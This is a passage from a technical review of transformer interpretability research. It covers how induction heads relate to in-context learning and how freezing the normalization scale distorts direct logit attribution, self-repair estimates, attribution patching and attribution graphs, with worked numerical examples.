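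In the 2023 exchange with Shlegeris and others, Olah wrote more bluntly that "we misunderstood the induction heads we were studying in the 2L models". He blamed the bug, which was in a library he had written, and didn't think it reflected the team's general understanding of induction heads. The 2021 text supports him, since it calls the two-head version the "minimal" one and mentions heads that match further back. The cause was a software bug, not a simplification of the transformer. But the team had picked this network as the simplest case of composition it could find, so a diagram with almost no composition may not have looked suspicious.

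### The evidence from 2022

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. One way to measure it is few-shot accuracy. The model sees a few solved examples and has to answer the next one, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The other is to compare how well the model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text.

Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it is more general, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific abilities. This measure, the token-loss difference, is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

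"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 networks through training, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It measured how much lower each network's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In networks with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could blend each key with the key before it, even in a one-layer network. With this change, one-layer networks also showed the jump, and two-layer networks showed it earlier.

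Their best evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only networks, almost all of the in-context learning, as they measured it, appeared to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and noted that the cost of a complete set grows faster than model size. They rated each argument for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large |
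|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | no rating |
| Examples of abstract behavior | no rating | no rating | plausibility |
| The known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | no rating | no rating |
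| Similarity of small and large models | no rating | no rating | analogy |

Part of the drop from left to right occurs because attention-only models have no MLP layers. In these models, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads and the current token, apart from normalization, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head is a principled way to measure its share. In a network with MLP layers, removing a head may also disrupt neurons that depended on it, or it may have little effect because another head can supply the necessary input.

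Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models "preliminary and indirect". They also suggested that the jump might instead mark the point where a network first learns to combine its layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

The question matters for safety because some researchers worried that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own. Olsson and colleagues reported no sign of this and suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism "at least in small models". Their findings are less reassuring if other mechanisms produce much of the in-context learning in large models.

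### What happens when researchers remove the heads

The first substantial tests on larger models seemed to confirm the claim. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated two letters, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy still fell to 65.3%, which suggests that the matching pattern itself mattered.

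*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with a rival explanation of in-context learning, function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "name the capital", that researchers can extract from certain heads and insert while the model processes another prompt. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over correct examples of a task, inserted the average while the model processed prompts whose answers they had shuffled, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

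They ranked the attention heads of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by induction score and by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both. But the top heads on either score usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing the top-scoring heads of one kind (between 1% and 20% of all heads) while keeping the top 2% of the other. They then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had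 similar effects, so that result would have been a poor guide to larger models.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their conclusion and that of 2022 mainly to this choice of measure, but also to the overlap between the two kinds of head and the use of small models. They are a little unfair to Olsson and colleagues on the last point, saying that they studied nothing but attention-only networks of one to three layers.

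Their method is also limited, because sparing the strongest function-vector heads meant sparing any of those heads that relied on induction. They showed that large models can do without the other induction heads on these tasks, but not that matching and copying play no part. Crosbie and Shutova's results are compatible with this, because they did not separate the two kinds of head and their labels appeared in the prompt, where a head could copy them.

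Induction heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads destroyed the ability to copy nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing the concept heads damaged those three but left exact copying intact. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it should have repeated. Two other models of similar size behaved much the same, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

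This partly supports a 2022 suggestion by Olsson and colleagues that large models use a "fuzzy" version of induction, which matches similar things instead of identical ones. They showed a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that did this for translation. Feucht and colleagues found something like it, but mostly in different heads from those that copy tokens.

Two studies from this autumn complicate this account. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether function vectors carry the output of "symbolic induction" heads, which detect abstract patterns such as ABA. When Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, was given no examples, inserting a function vector raised its accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Accuracy still reached 65% with seven symbolic induction heads switched off, and switching them off made no difference on the pattern ABB. The function vector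 could replace these heads' output fully for one rule and partly for the other, so the two mechanisms may be less separate than the ablations suggest.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard model with 3 billion parameters, another grew during training by duplicating layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads more for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on its design as well as its size.

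### Training a model to copy less

Large models might have needed induction heads to learn few-shot tasks, even if they no longer need them to perform those tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, and no head made the opposite change. They speculated that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

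*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht et al., 2025) tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with almost no reward for copying. The training loss left out the second token of any pair that repeated an earlier one in the text, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on matching, compared with 12 in the normal model.

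The model that never went through the sudden jump did nearly as well as the normal model on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, with 19.5% correct against 20.6%. It did better when the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at similar times, so a sudden, large-scale switch to copying apparently isn't necessary. A small amount of induction may still be, because some matching heads survived. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison rests on one training run per model.

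Şahin and colleagues also measured the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the jump disappeared in the normal model too. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed is real, but it mainly reflects copying, so it is weak evidence about few-shot learning in general.

The attention-only networks only partly explain the excessive claim. They supplied the candidate mechanism and the most convincing ablations, which were easier to interpret because the networks had no MLP layers. But the measure Olsson and colleagues used would have favored induction heads in any kind of network.

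### What carried over to larger models

Induction heads do appear in models of every size researchers have examined, provided the model has more than one layer. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads had matching scores of at least 0.3, with some as high as 0.98. Feucht and colleagues' nonsense task shows that exact copying still depends on such heads.

However, copying depends on more than a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads by how strongly their weights connect them, then removes the group that contains most of the induction heads. Five heads identified by their behavior accounted for 60.8% of the model's gain from seeing random tokens a second time, and the whole group accounted for nearly all of it. Removing any one of the other heads in the group had almost no effect, so they probably serve as backups for one another. Removing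 the whole group had similar effects in six models, from GPT-2 small to a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

MLP layers may matter for copying as well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong matching heads in eight small models, but removing the top one had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer next to it often did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so the comparison is uneven, and it doesn't show that the MLP does the copying. But such a dependence could not have been found in a network without MLP layers.

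Later writers do not always mention the limits of the 2022 evidence. A textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) correctly says that induction heads emerge at the same time as in-context learning rises sharply. But the literature review in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with showing that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", and doesn't mention that they removed heads only in small models.

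## Crediting parts of a model while holding normalization fixed

To measure what induction heads contribute, researchers removed them and ran the model again. This method takes one run per component, and its result includes the resulting changes in every later layer. Direct logit attribution is quicker because it credits every component from one ordinary run. It treats the scale in the final normalization as fixed, and some newer methods do the same at every layer. Holding the scale fixed can cause large errors, but researchers have also blamed normalization for errors that had another cause.

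### Folding and freezing

Folding the constant parts of normalization into the neighbouring weights is exact. If x̂ is the residual stream vector after the mean subtraction and the division by σ, the next layer computes

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the entries of γ on its diagonal. The two brackets on the right don't depend on the text, so software can compute them once and store them as a new weight matrix and a new bias. The folded model gives the same output as the original on every text.

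Folding can still go wrong. Some models, for instance, have an extra normalization step after a block, which a script written for GPT-2 would ignore. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends looking for this step, folding its γ, and testing the result to about nine decimal places before crediting individual heads. The credits should then add up to between 90% and 110% of the real total. A lower limit alone wouldn't catch totals that are too large.

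Freezing deals with the division by σ, which folding can't remove. The researcher records σ at each position during a run, then treats it as a fixed number. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a transformer that plays the board game Othello, describes this as a widely used trick that leaves the result of the computation unchanged. That is correct for the recorded run. But the frozen model can give the wrong answer when a researcher uses it to work out what would happen without some component, because the real model would then compute a different σ.

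The usual defence of freezing is geometric. After the mean subtraction, σ is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector r, and removing a component c changes the squared length to

|r − c|² = |r|² − 2 r·c + |c|²

Suppose c is 5% as long as r. If the two are at right angles, removing c changes r's length by about 0.1%. If they point the same way, removing c shortens r by 5%. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, argued that vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles unless they are correlated, and guessed that normalization would therefore hardly affect small changes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) cites Nanda's intuition, along with some theoretical and experimental support, to justify treating the scale as constant. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites that paper in turn. The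 weak point in Nanda's argument is the assumption that the vectors are uncorrelated, since many components of a trained model push the residual stream in similar directions.

### A component with no credit but a real effect

Let r be the final residual stream at some position, c the output of one component, and u the direction in the unembedding matrix that belongs to the token of interest. S is the normalization scale for r, and S′ is the scale for r − c. After folding, and leaving aside constants, the two quantities are:

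- direct logit attribution = (c · u) / S
- true direct effect = (r · u) / S − ((r − c) · u) / S′

The true direct effect is the real logit minus the logit the model would produce if c were missing from the final sum and every other component's output stayed the same.

Direct logit attribution can differ from a component's true direct effect, as a two-dimensional example shows. For simplicity, suppose normalization divides a vector by its length. The residual stream is (3, 4), the component is (0, 4) and the logit direction is (1, 0). The residual stream has length 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives the component 0 because it has nothing in the logit direction. But removing the component leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the logit rises to 1.0. The component lowers the logit by making the vector longer, and its true direct effect is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

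| Component | Direct logit attribution | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Credits computed with the scale frozen add up to the logit, unlike the true direct effects. This is a good reason to freeze the scale when splitting a logit into parts without a remainder. But the split doesn't show what would happen if one of the parts were missing.

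Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the error:

true direct effect − attribution = (S/S′ − 1) × (attribution − logit)

The whole logit appears on the right-hand side, so a small change in scale can matter. Suppose the logit is 10, a head's attribution is 0.1, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%. The head's true direct effect is then about −0.1, so direct logit attribution has the wrong sign.

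*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the rescaling as the mildest of three sources of error in such scores. It argues that the scale is about the same for every head at a given step, so it inflates the scores without changing their order. That is true of the recorded scale, but removing different heads changes the scale by different amounts. If (3, 4) also contains a component (−0.5, 0), that component has an attribution of −0.1 and a true direct effect of −0.06. The component (0, 4) actually lowers the logit about seven times as much as (−0.5, 0) does, but attribution ranks them in the opposite order.

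The more serious errors on the list come from later heads that amplify or cancel an earlier head's output, and from MLP layers that transform it. Direct logit attribution leaves out both by design, and so does the true direct effect.

### The measured error in GPT-2 small

Baroni and colleagues compared attribution with true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, after filtering out sequences with tokens that didn't occur in a dataset similar to GPT-2's training data. At each position they looked at the logit of the token that actually came next. They measured error as the average absolute difference between attribution and true direct effect, divided by the average absolute size of the true direct effect.

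| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, with normalization | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned to work without normalization | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The fine-tuned version with normalization controls for the effect of extra training. The 49% is the important result. The zero follows from the algebra, because S and S′ are the same constant without normalization, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct.

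This figure is an average over heads and tokens, and individual attributions can be much more or less accurate. Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect, so they divided one average by another. For the same reason, researchers can't correct an attribution by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

The 49% figure also depends on the choice of reference. Removing a head's output tends to change the scale more than replacing it with a typical output, so using a typical output as the reference would probably give a smaller error. The formulas also use the logit itself instead of its distance from the average logit. Shifting all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, and part of the 49% may be a shift of this kind.

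A measured error of this size doesn't by itself overturn any published circuit. If a few heads have far larger attributions than the rest, they will probably still stand out after the correction. The error matters more for heads with small attributions and for claims about exactly how much a head contributes.

### Self-repair that comes from rescaling

When researchers ablated heads, the logit often fell by less than direct logit attribution predicted. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name, for example, backup heads take over if the main ones are missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this effect on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2, Llama-7B and the Pythia family. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

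self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's attribution

If a head has an attribution of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the attribution a "direct effect", but they compute it with the normalization scale frozen at its original value.

They had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. But they also found it in the last layer of Pythia models whose attention and MLP layers run side by side. A head there has no later component that could react to its absence, which leaves only the final normalization. For such a head,

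change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in attribution

If ablating the head shrinks the scale, S/S′ is greater than 1 and every other component's contribution grows. With a logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.03, removing a head with an attribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only about 0.2. This matches the result in the example above, although no component has changed its output to compensate. When the replacement output is zero, the equation is also the same as the one for the attribution error. Part of what looks like repair after an ablation is therefore the error in direct logit attribution.

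To check whether the scale shrinks, Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M across a million tokens and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's attribution was highest. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

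They tentatively suggest that the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, particularly when several components favour the right token, while the replacement doesn't. The geometric argument for freezing must assume there is no such correlation. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

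Rushing and Nanda estimate the effect at around 30%, but they describe this figure inconsistently. It is possibly 30% of self-repair in the introduction, around 30% of a head's direct effect in the results, and at most about 30% of self-repair in the discussion.

According to the appendix on the calculation, the researchers divided the self-repair due to normalization by the head's attribution on each token. They used only the 2% of tokens with the highest attribution, and they counted ratios below 0% as 0% and ratios above 100% as 100%. In most of the models, the ratio averaged around 30% in many layers.

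The figure is therefore a share of the head's own contribution, not of the total self-repair. For a head with an attribution of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, it would be 0.15, or half of the repair.

Limiting values to between 0% and 100% also affects the average. Four tokens with values of −80%, 0%, 20% and 250% would average 47.5% without the limits and 30% with them. Rushing and Nanda note that normalization often gave back more than the head had contributed, so one could also read the figure as the share of cases in which this happens. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

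The rest of self-repair comes from later heads and MLP layers that do change their outputs, including neurons that had been cancelling the head. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but they now think the part due to normalization is a side effect of the mathematics. They find that part notable because interpretability researchers often treat LayerNorm as a technicality to approximate as linear or ignore, and they cite the 2021 framework paper as an example.

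For ablation experiments, they recommend either not replacing activations with zeros or freezing the normalization scale. Freezing the scale makes direct logit attribution a poor guide to the effect of removing a component, but it can be a useful control when a researcher wants to keep rescaling out of an ablation. They are less worried about the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the others and will stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components could still be wrongly included or left out.

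### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests which parts of a model carry a particular piece of information. A researcher takes two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two names appears twice. The model runs on one of them, the corrupted prompt, while the researcher inserts a single activation from the other, the clean prompt. If the model now favours the clean answer, the activation carried the detail. Each test needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda began developing at Anthropic, estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

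estimated change = gradient at the corrupted run · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Nanda put the speedup at about 30,000 times for testing every head of GPT-2 XL at every position in a 100-token prompt. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the first MLP layer and for whole residual stream vectors.

This surprised Nanda, who had expected the method to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer, where little remains between it and the logits. He attributed the failure largely to normalization, a "particularly thorny non-linearity". Scaling a vector doesn't change its normalized value, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. If the corrupted residual stream is (5, 0), the clean one is (0, 5) and the logit direction is (1, 0), the patch takes the logit from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts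 no change.

The argument is mathematically correct, and Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve once they removed normalization. They tested this on 480 prompts from the name-choosing task, with different names, places and objects. In each version of GPT-2 small, they patched the residual stream before every block, where the estimates tend to be worst.

For each layer, they added up the absolute errors at all token positions in the fine-tuned control and subtracted the same sum for the version without normalization. A positive difference would mean removing normalization had helped. The average across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

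Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Nanda had listed several of these, including the attention softmax and MLP neurons. The experiment suggests that fixing normalization alone won't make attribution patching reliable, but it covers only one task and one small model. It also doesn't prove that normalization is harmless, since the errors from normalization may overlap with errors that the other parts cause anyway.

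Some methods freeze the scale to get better estimates. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) starts from a technique that multiplies each part of the input by its gradient. For the vector (3, 4) in the earlier example, this gives (3, 0) a credit of 0.384 and (0, 4) a credit of −0.384. These credits sum to zero, although the logit is 0.6. The paper then treats the scale as a constant, which changes the credits to 0.6 and 0, so they sum to the logit. But this makes the credit for (0, 4) less accurate, because −0.384 was close to its true direct effect.

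*RelP* (2025) applies the same rule to attribution patching and reports more faithful results. It also changes how the method handles activation functions and multiplicative gates, so the improvement doesn't show that freezing helps on its own.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order term, which allows for curvature from any source. In the example where the logit falls from 1 to 0, such a term would predict a fall of 0.5. The paper tests its corrections on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The largest reduction in error it reports is 82%, for a multi-step version tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

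### Normalization in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs hold normalization scales and attention patterns fixed throughout the network, at the values they took when the original model ran on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by also replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate them using features that are mostly inactive, and adding a constant to correct its errors on that prompt. The resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

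Each edge of the graph links an earlier feature s to a later feature t:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The researchers find the weight by taking a derivative while treating the frozen quantities as constants. The edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input, which wouldn't happen if the scales could vary.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement model matches the original by making corresponding perturbations in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions of the effects gradually diverged, while their sizes could differ enormously. The researchers suspect that the missing normalization causes the difference in size.

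The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a perturbation adds (0, 8) to the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. A model with frozen normalization still divides by 5, so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 2.4, whereas a model that recomputes the length gets 0.97. Real normalization keeps the result at length 1 however large the perturbation is, but the frozen version has no upper limit, and the excess can grow from layer to layer.

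The mismatch can't come from attention, because the researchers froze the attention patterns in the original model too, but it could come from errors in the transcoder. Effect sizes were further off with larger transcoders, even though the normalization scales were fixed in the same way for all of them, so normalization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Freezing normalization in both models would help separate the two causes.

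The graphs are still useful for forming hypotheses. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the feature. Ameisen and colleagues advise checking any mechanism found in a graph with perturbation experiments.

Work from 2026 mostly keeps this design. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) freezes the nonlinear steps when it computes a graph, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a Gemma 3 model that processes images and text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the result describes how a small change would spread through a fixed computation. If one feature affects a later one only by changing the scale, as (0, 4) does in the example, such a graph has no edge from the first to the second, however strong the effect.

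## What normalization computes, and what removing it shows

Holding the normalization scale fixed is most misleading if trained models contain components that act mainly through that scale. If they don't, normalization mainly keeps each layer's input at a familiar size, and a description that omits it misses little. Researchers have found such components in the last layer of GPT-2 and several other models, where they regulate the model's confidence. The best evidence that omitting normalization misses little is that versions of GPT-2 retrained to work without it have nearly the same loss.

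### Neurons that act through the scale

Dividing all the logits by the same number greater than 1 makes a model less confident without changing which token it ranks first. For example, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives the first token 87% of the probability, and halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 lowers that to 67%. The final normalization divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length, so a component could halve the logits by doubling that length. To avoid changing the logits in any other way, it would have to write in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero.

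GPT-2 small has such directions, which is surprising because its unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and so has room to use all 768. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values are close to zero from about the 755th on. A few neurons in the last MLP layer have unusually large output weights and write almost exclusively in the directions with near-zero values. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. They are called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

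To find out how the neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured two quantities:

- total effect = average absolute change in the loss
- direct effect = the same, with the normalization scale held at its original value

The share of the effect that runs through the scale is then 1 − direct effect / total effect. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed a lot for six confidence neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution would have missed most of these confidence neurons' effect.

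About 80% of the confidence neurons' effect ran through the scale in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean as LayerNorm does, so the mechanism doesn't depend on that step. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, the share was only 30% to 40%. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training details explain the difference, and one of these may be dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had a more pronounced set of ignored directions.

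The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's top guess is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one web text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

The neuron is also active when text repeats, which is when induction heads make the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they kept the neuron's activation during the copy from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, the entropy fell by up to 70%. When they instead forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level before the repetition. So in GPT-2 small, induction heads also trigger a mechanism that limits confidence in the copied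 token. The two-layer account of induction leaves out this mechanism and could not include it without also including normalization.

Holding down some of the six neurons instead raised the entropy slightly. The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium together, the entropy fell by just over 3% and the loss changed by 0.1%.

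### What a division can compute

Normalization could in principle do much more than adjust confidence, since dividing a vector by its length is nonlinear. For example, if we add 2 to the first coordinate of points on the unit circle and divide each resulting vector by its length, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both end up at (1, 0), while (0, 1) ends up at (0.89, 0.45). Much like an absolute value, the new first coordinate separates the two extremes from the middle, which no linear function can do.

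Heimersheim cites experiments on toy models in which normalization was the only nonlinear step. One of these networks, three units wide, learned to separate two interleaved spirals. But in two or three dimensions, a small shift can greatly change a vector's length, whereas most single components of GPT-2 small change it only slightly. Confidence neurons, which have large weights, are an exception. Normalization may therefore compute far less in a language model than the toy models show it can.

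### Features hidden by an extra normalization step

Anthropic's researchers found a different use of normalization while trying to make MLP neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

This function keeps a single large entry nearly intact and shrinks a pattern spread over many entries, so it favors using one neuron per feature. On its own, it seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models that used it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm directly after the function restored performance. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60% of the neurons in the new models and 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

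The researchers had added the LayerNorm to help with training, but came to suspect that it also let superposition be "smuggled through". An example with four neurons illustrates how:

| Input | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread-out pattern's largest entry is almost nine times smaller than the concentrated pattern's, so a person looking for strong activations would ignore it. LayerNorm then restores the spread-out pattern to full strength before the next layer receives it.

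One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". Examples unrelated to these words were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among weak activations. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the check was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one neuron. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that looking only at activations before the LayerNorm could create "a false sense that one understands all the features".

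The finding shows that small activations can matter when a later step rescales them. It doesn't show that standard LayerNorm hides features, because ordinary transformers have no normalization at this point in the network.

### A limit on self-attention that depends on ε

Theorists also simplify transformers, and their proofs let us say exactly when normalization matters. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) asked whether a transformer can solve PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the right answer. Hahn's definition of a transformer doesn't mention normalization. After the attention step, the transformer applies some function to the vector at each position.

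The strongest result concerns "hard" attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can draw so much of the heads' attention that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Such a network therefore can't solve PARITY for long strings.

The result is weaker for real transformers, which use softmax attention. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. A network could still give the right answer every time, but on long strings its probabilities would be close to 50%, and its loss would approach 1 bit, the same as for guessing.

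Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer by hand that solves PARITY at every length. The basic version has no normalization, and its confidence shrinks as Hahn predicted. For even n, its output is

s = ±2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a positive constant and the sign gives the answer. Chiang and Cholak then used normalization to restore the confidence. They added a layer that reduces the vector to (s, −s, 0, …, 0). If it has d entries and ε is zero, LayerNorm turns it into

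(±√(d/2), ∓√(d/2), 0, …, 0)

Normalization keeps only the sign of s, so the output no longer depends on the length of the string. A large enough final weight then makes the loss arbitrarily small.

This works because the output of LayerNorm with ε = 0 jumps as s passes through zero, whereas Hahn's proof assumes that small changes in a function's input cause only proportionally small changes in its output. But every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of sets ε to a small positive number, which makes the assumption hold again. With d = 8 and ε = 0.00001, LayerNorm turns an s of 0.1 into 2.00, but an s of 0.0001 into only 0.03. In the version without normalization, s is already that small for strings of about 140 symbols.

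In Chiang and Cholak's tests, normalization with a positive ε lowered the loss, but the loss still rose towards 1 bit as the strings grew. Transformers they trained on PARITY failed to learn it at all. So Hahn's limit for softmax attention still applies to transformers as people build them, although the definition leaves normalization out. Chiang and Cholak doubted that the achievable loss is a useful measure of what transformers can express, since it can depend on such small details.

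### Retraining GPT-2 without normalization

The case for leaving normalization out of a description rests mainly on experiments with GPT-2. Heimersheim replaced the scale σ with a fixed average. The first position needed a separate average for most of the process because σ is unusually large there. When this change was made in every layer of GPT-2 small at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, even with further training. Guessing at random among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

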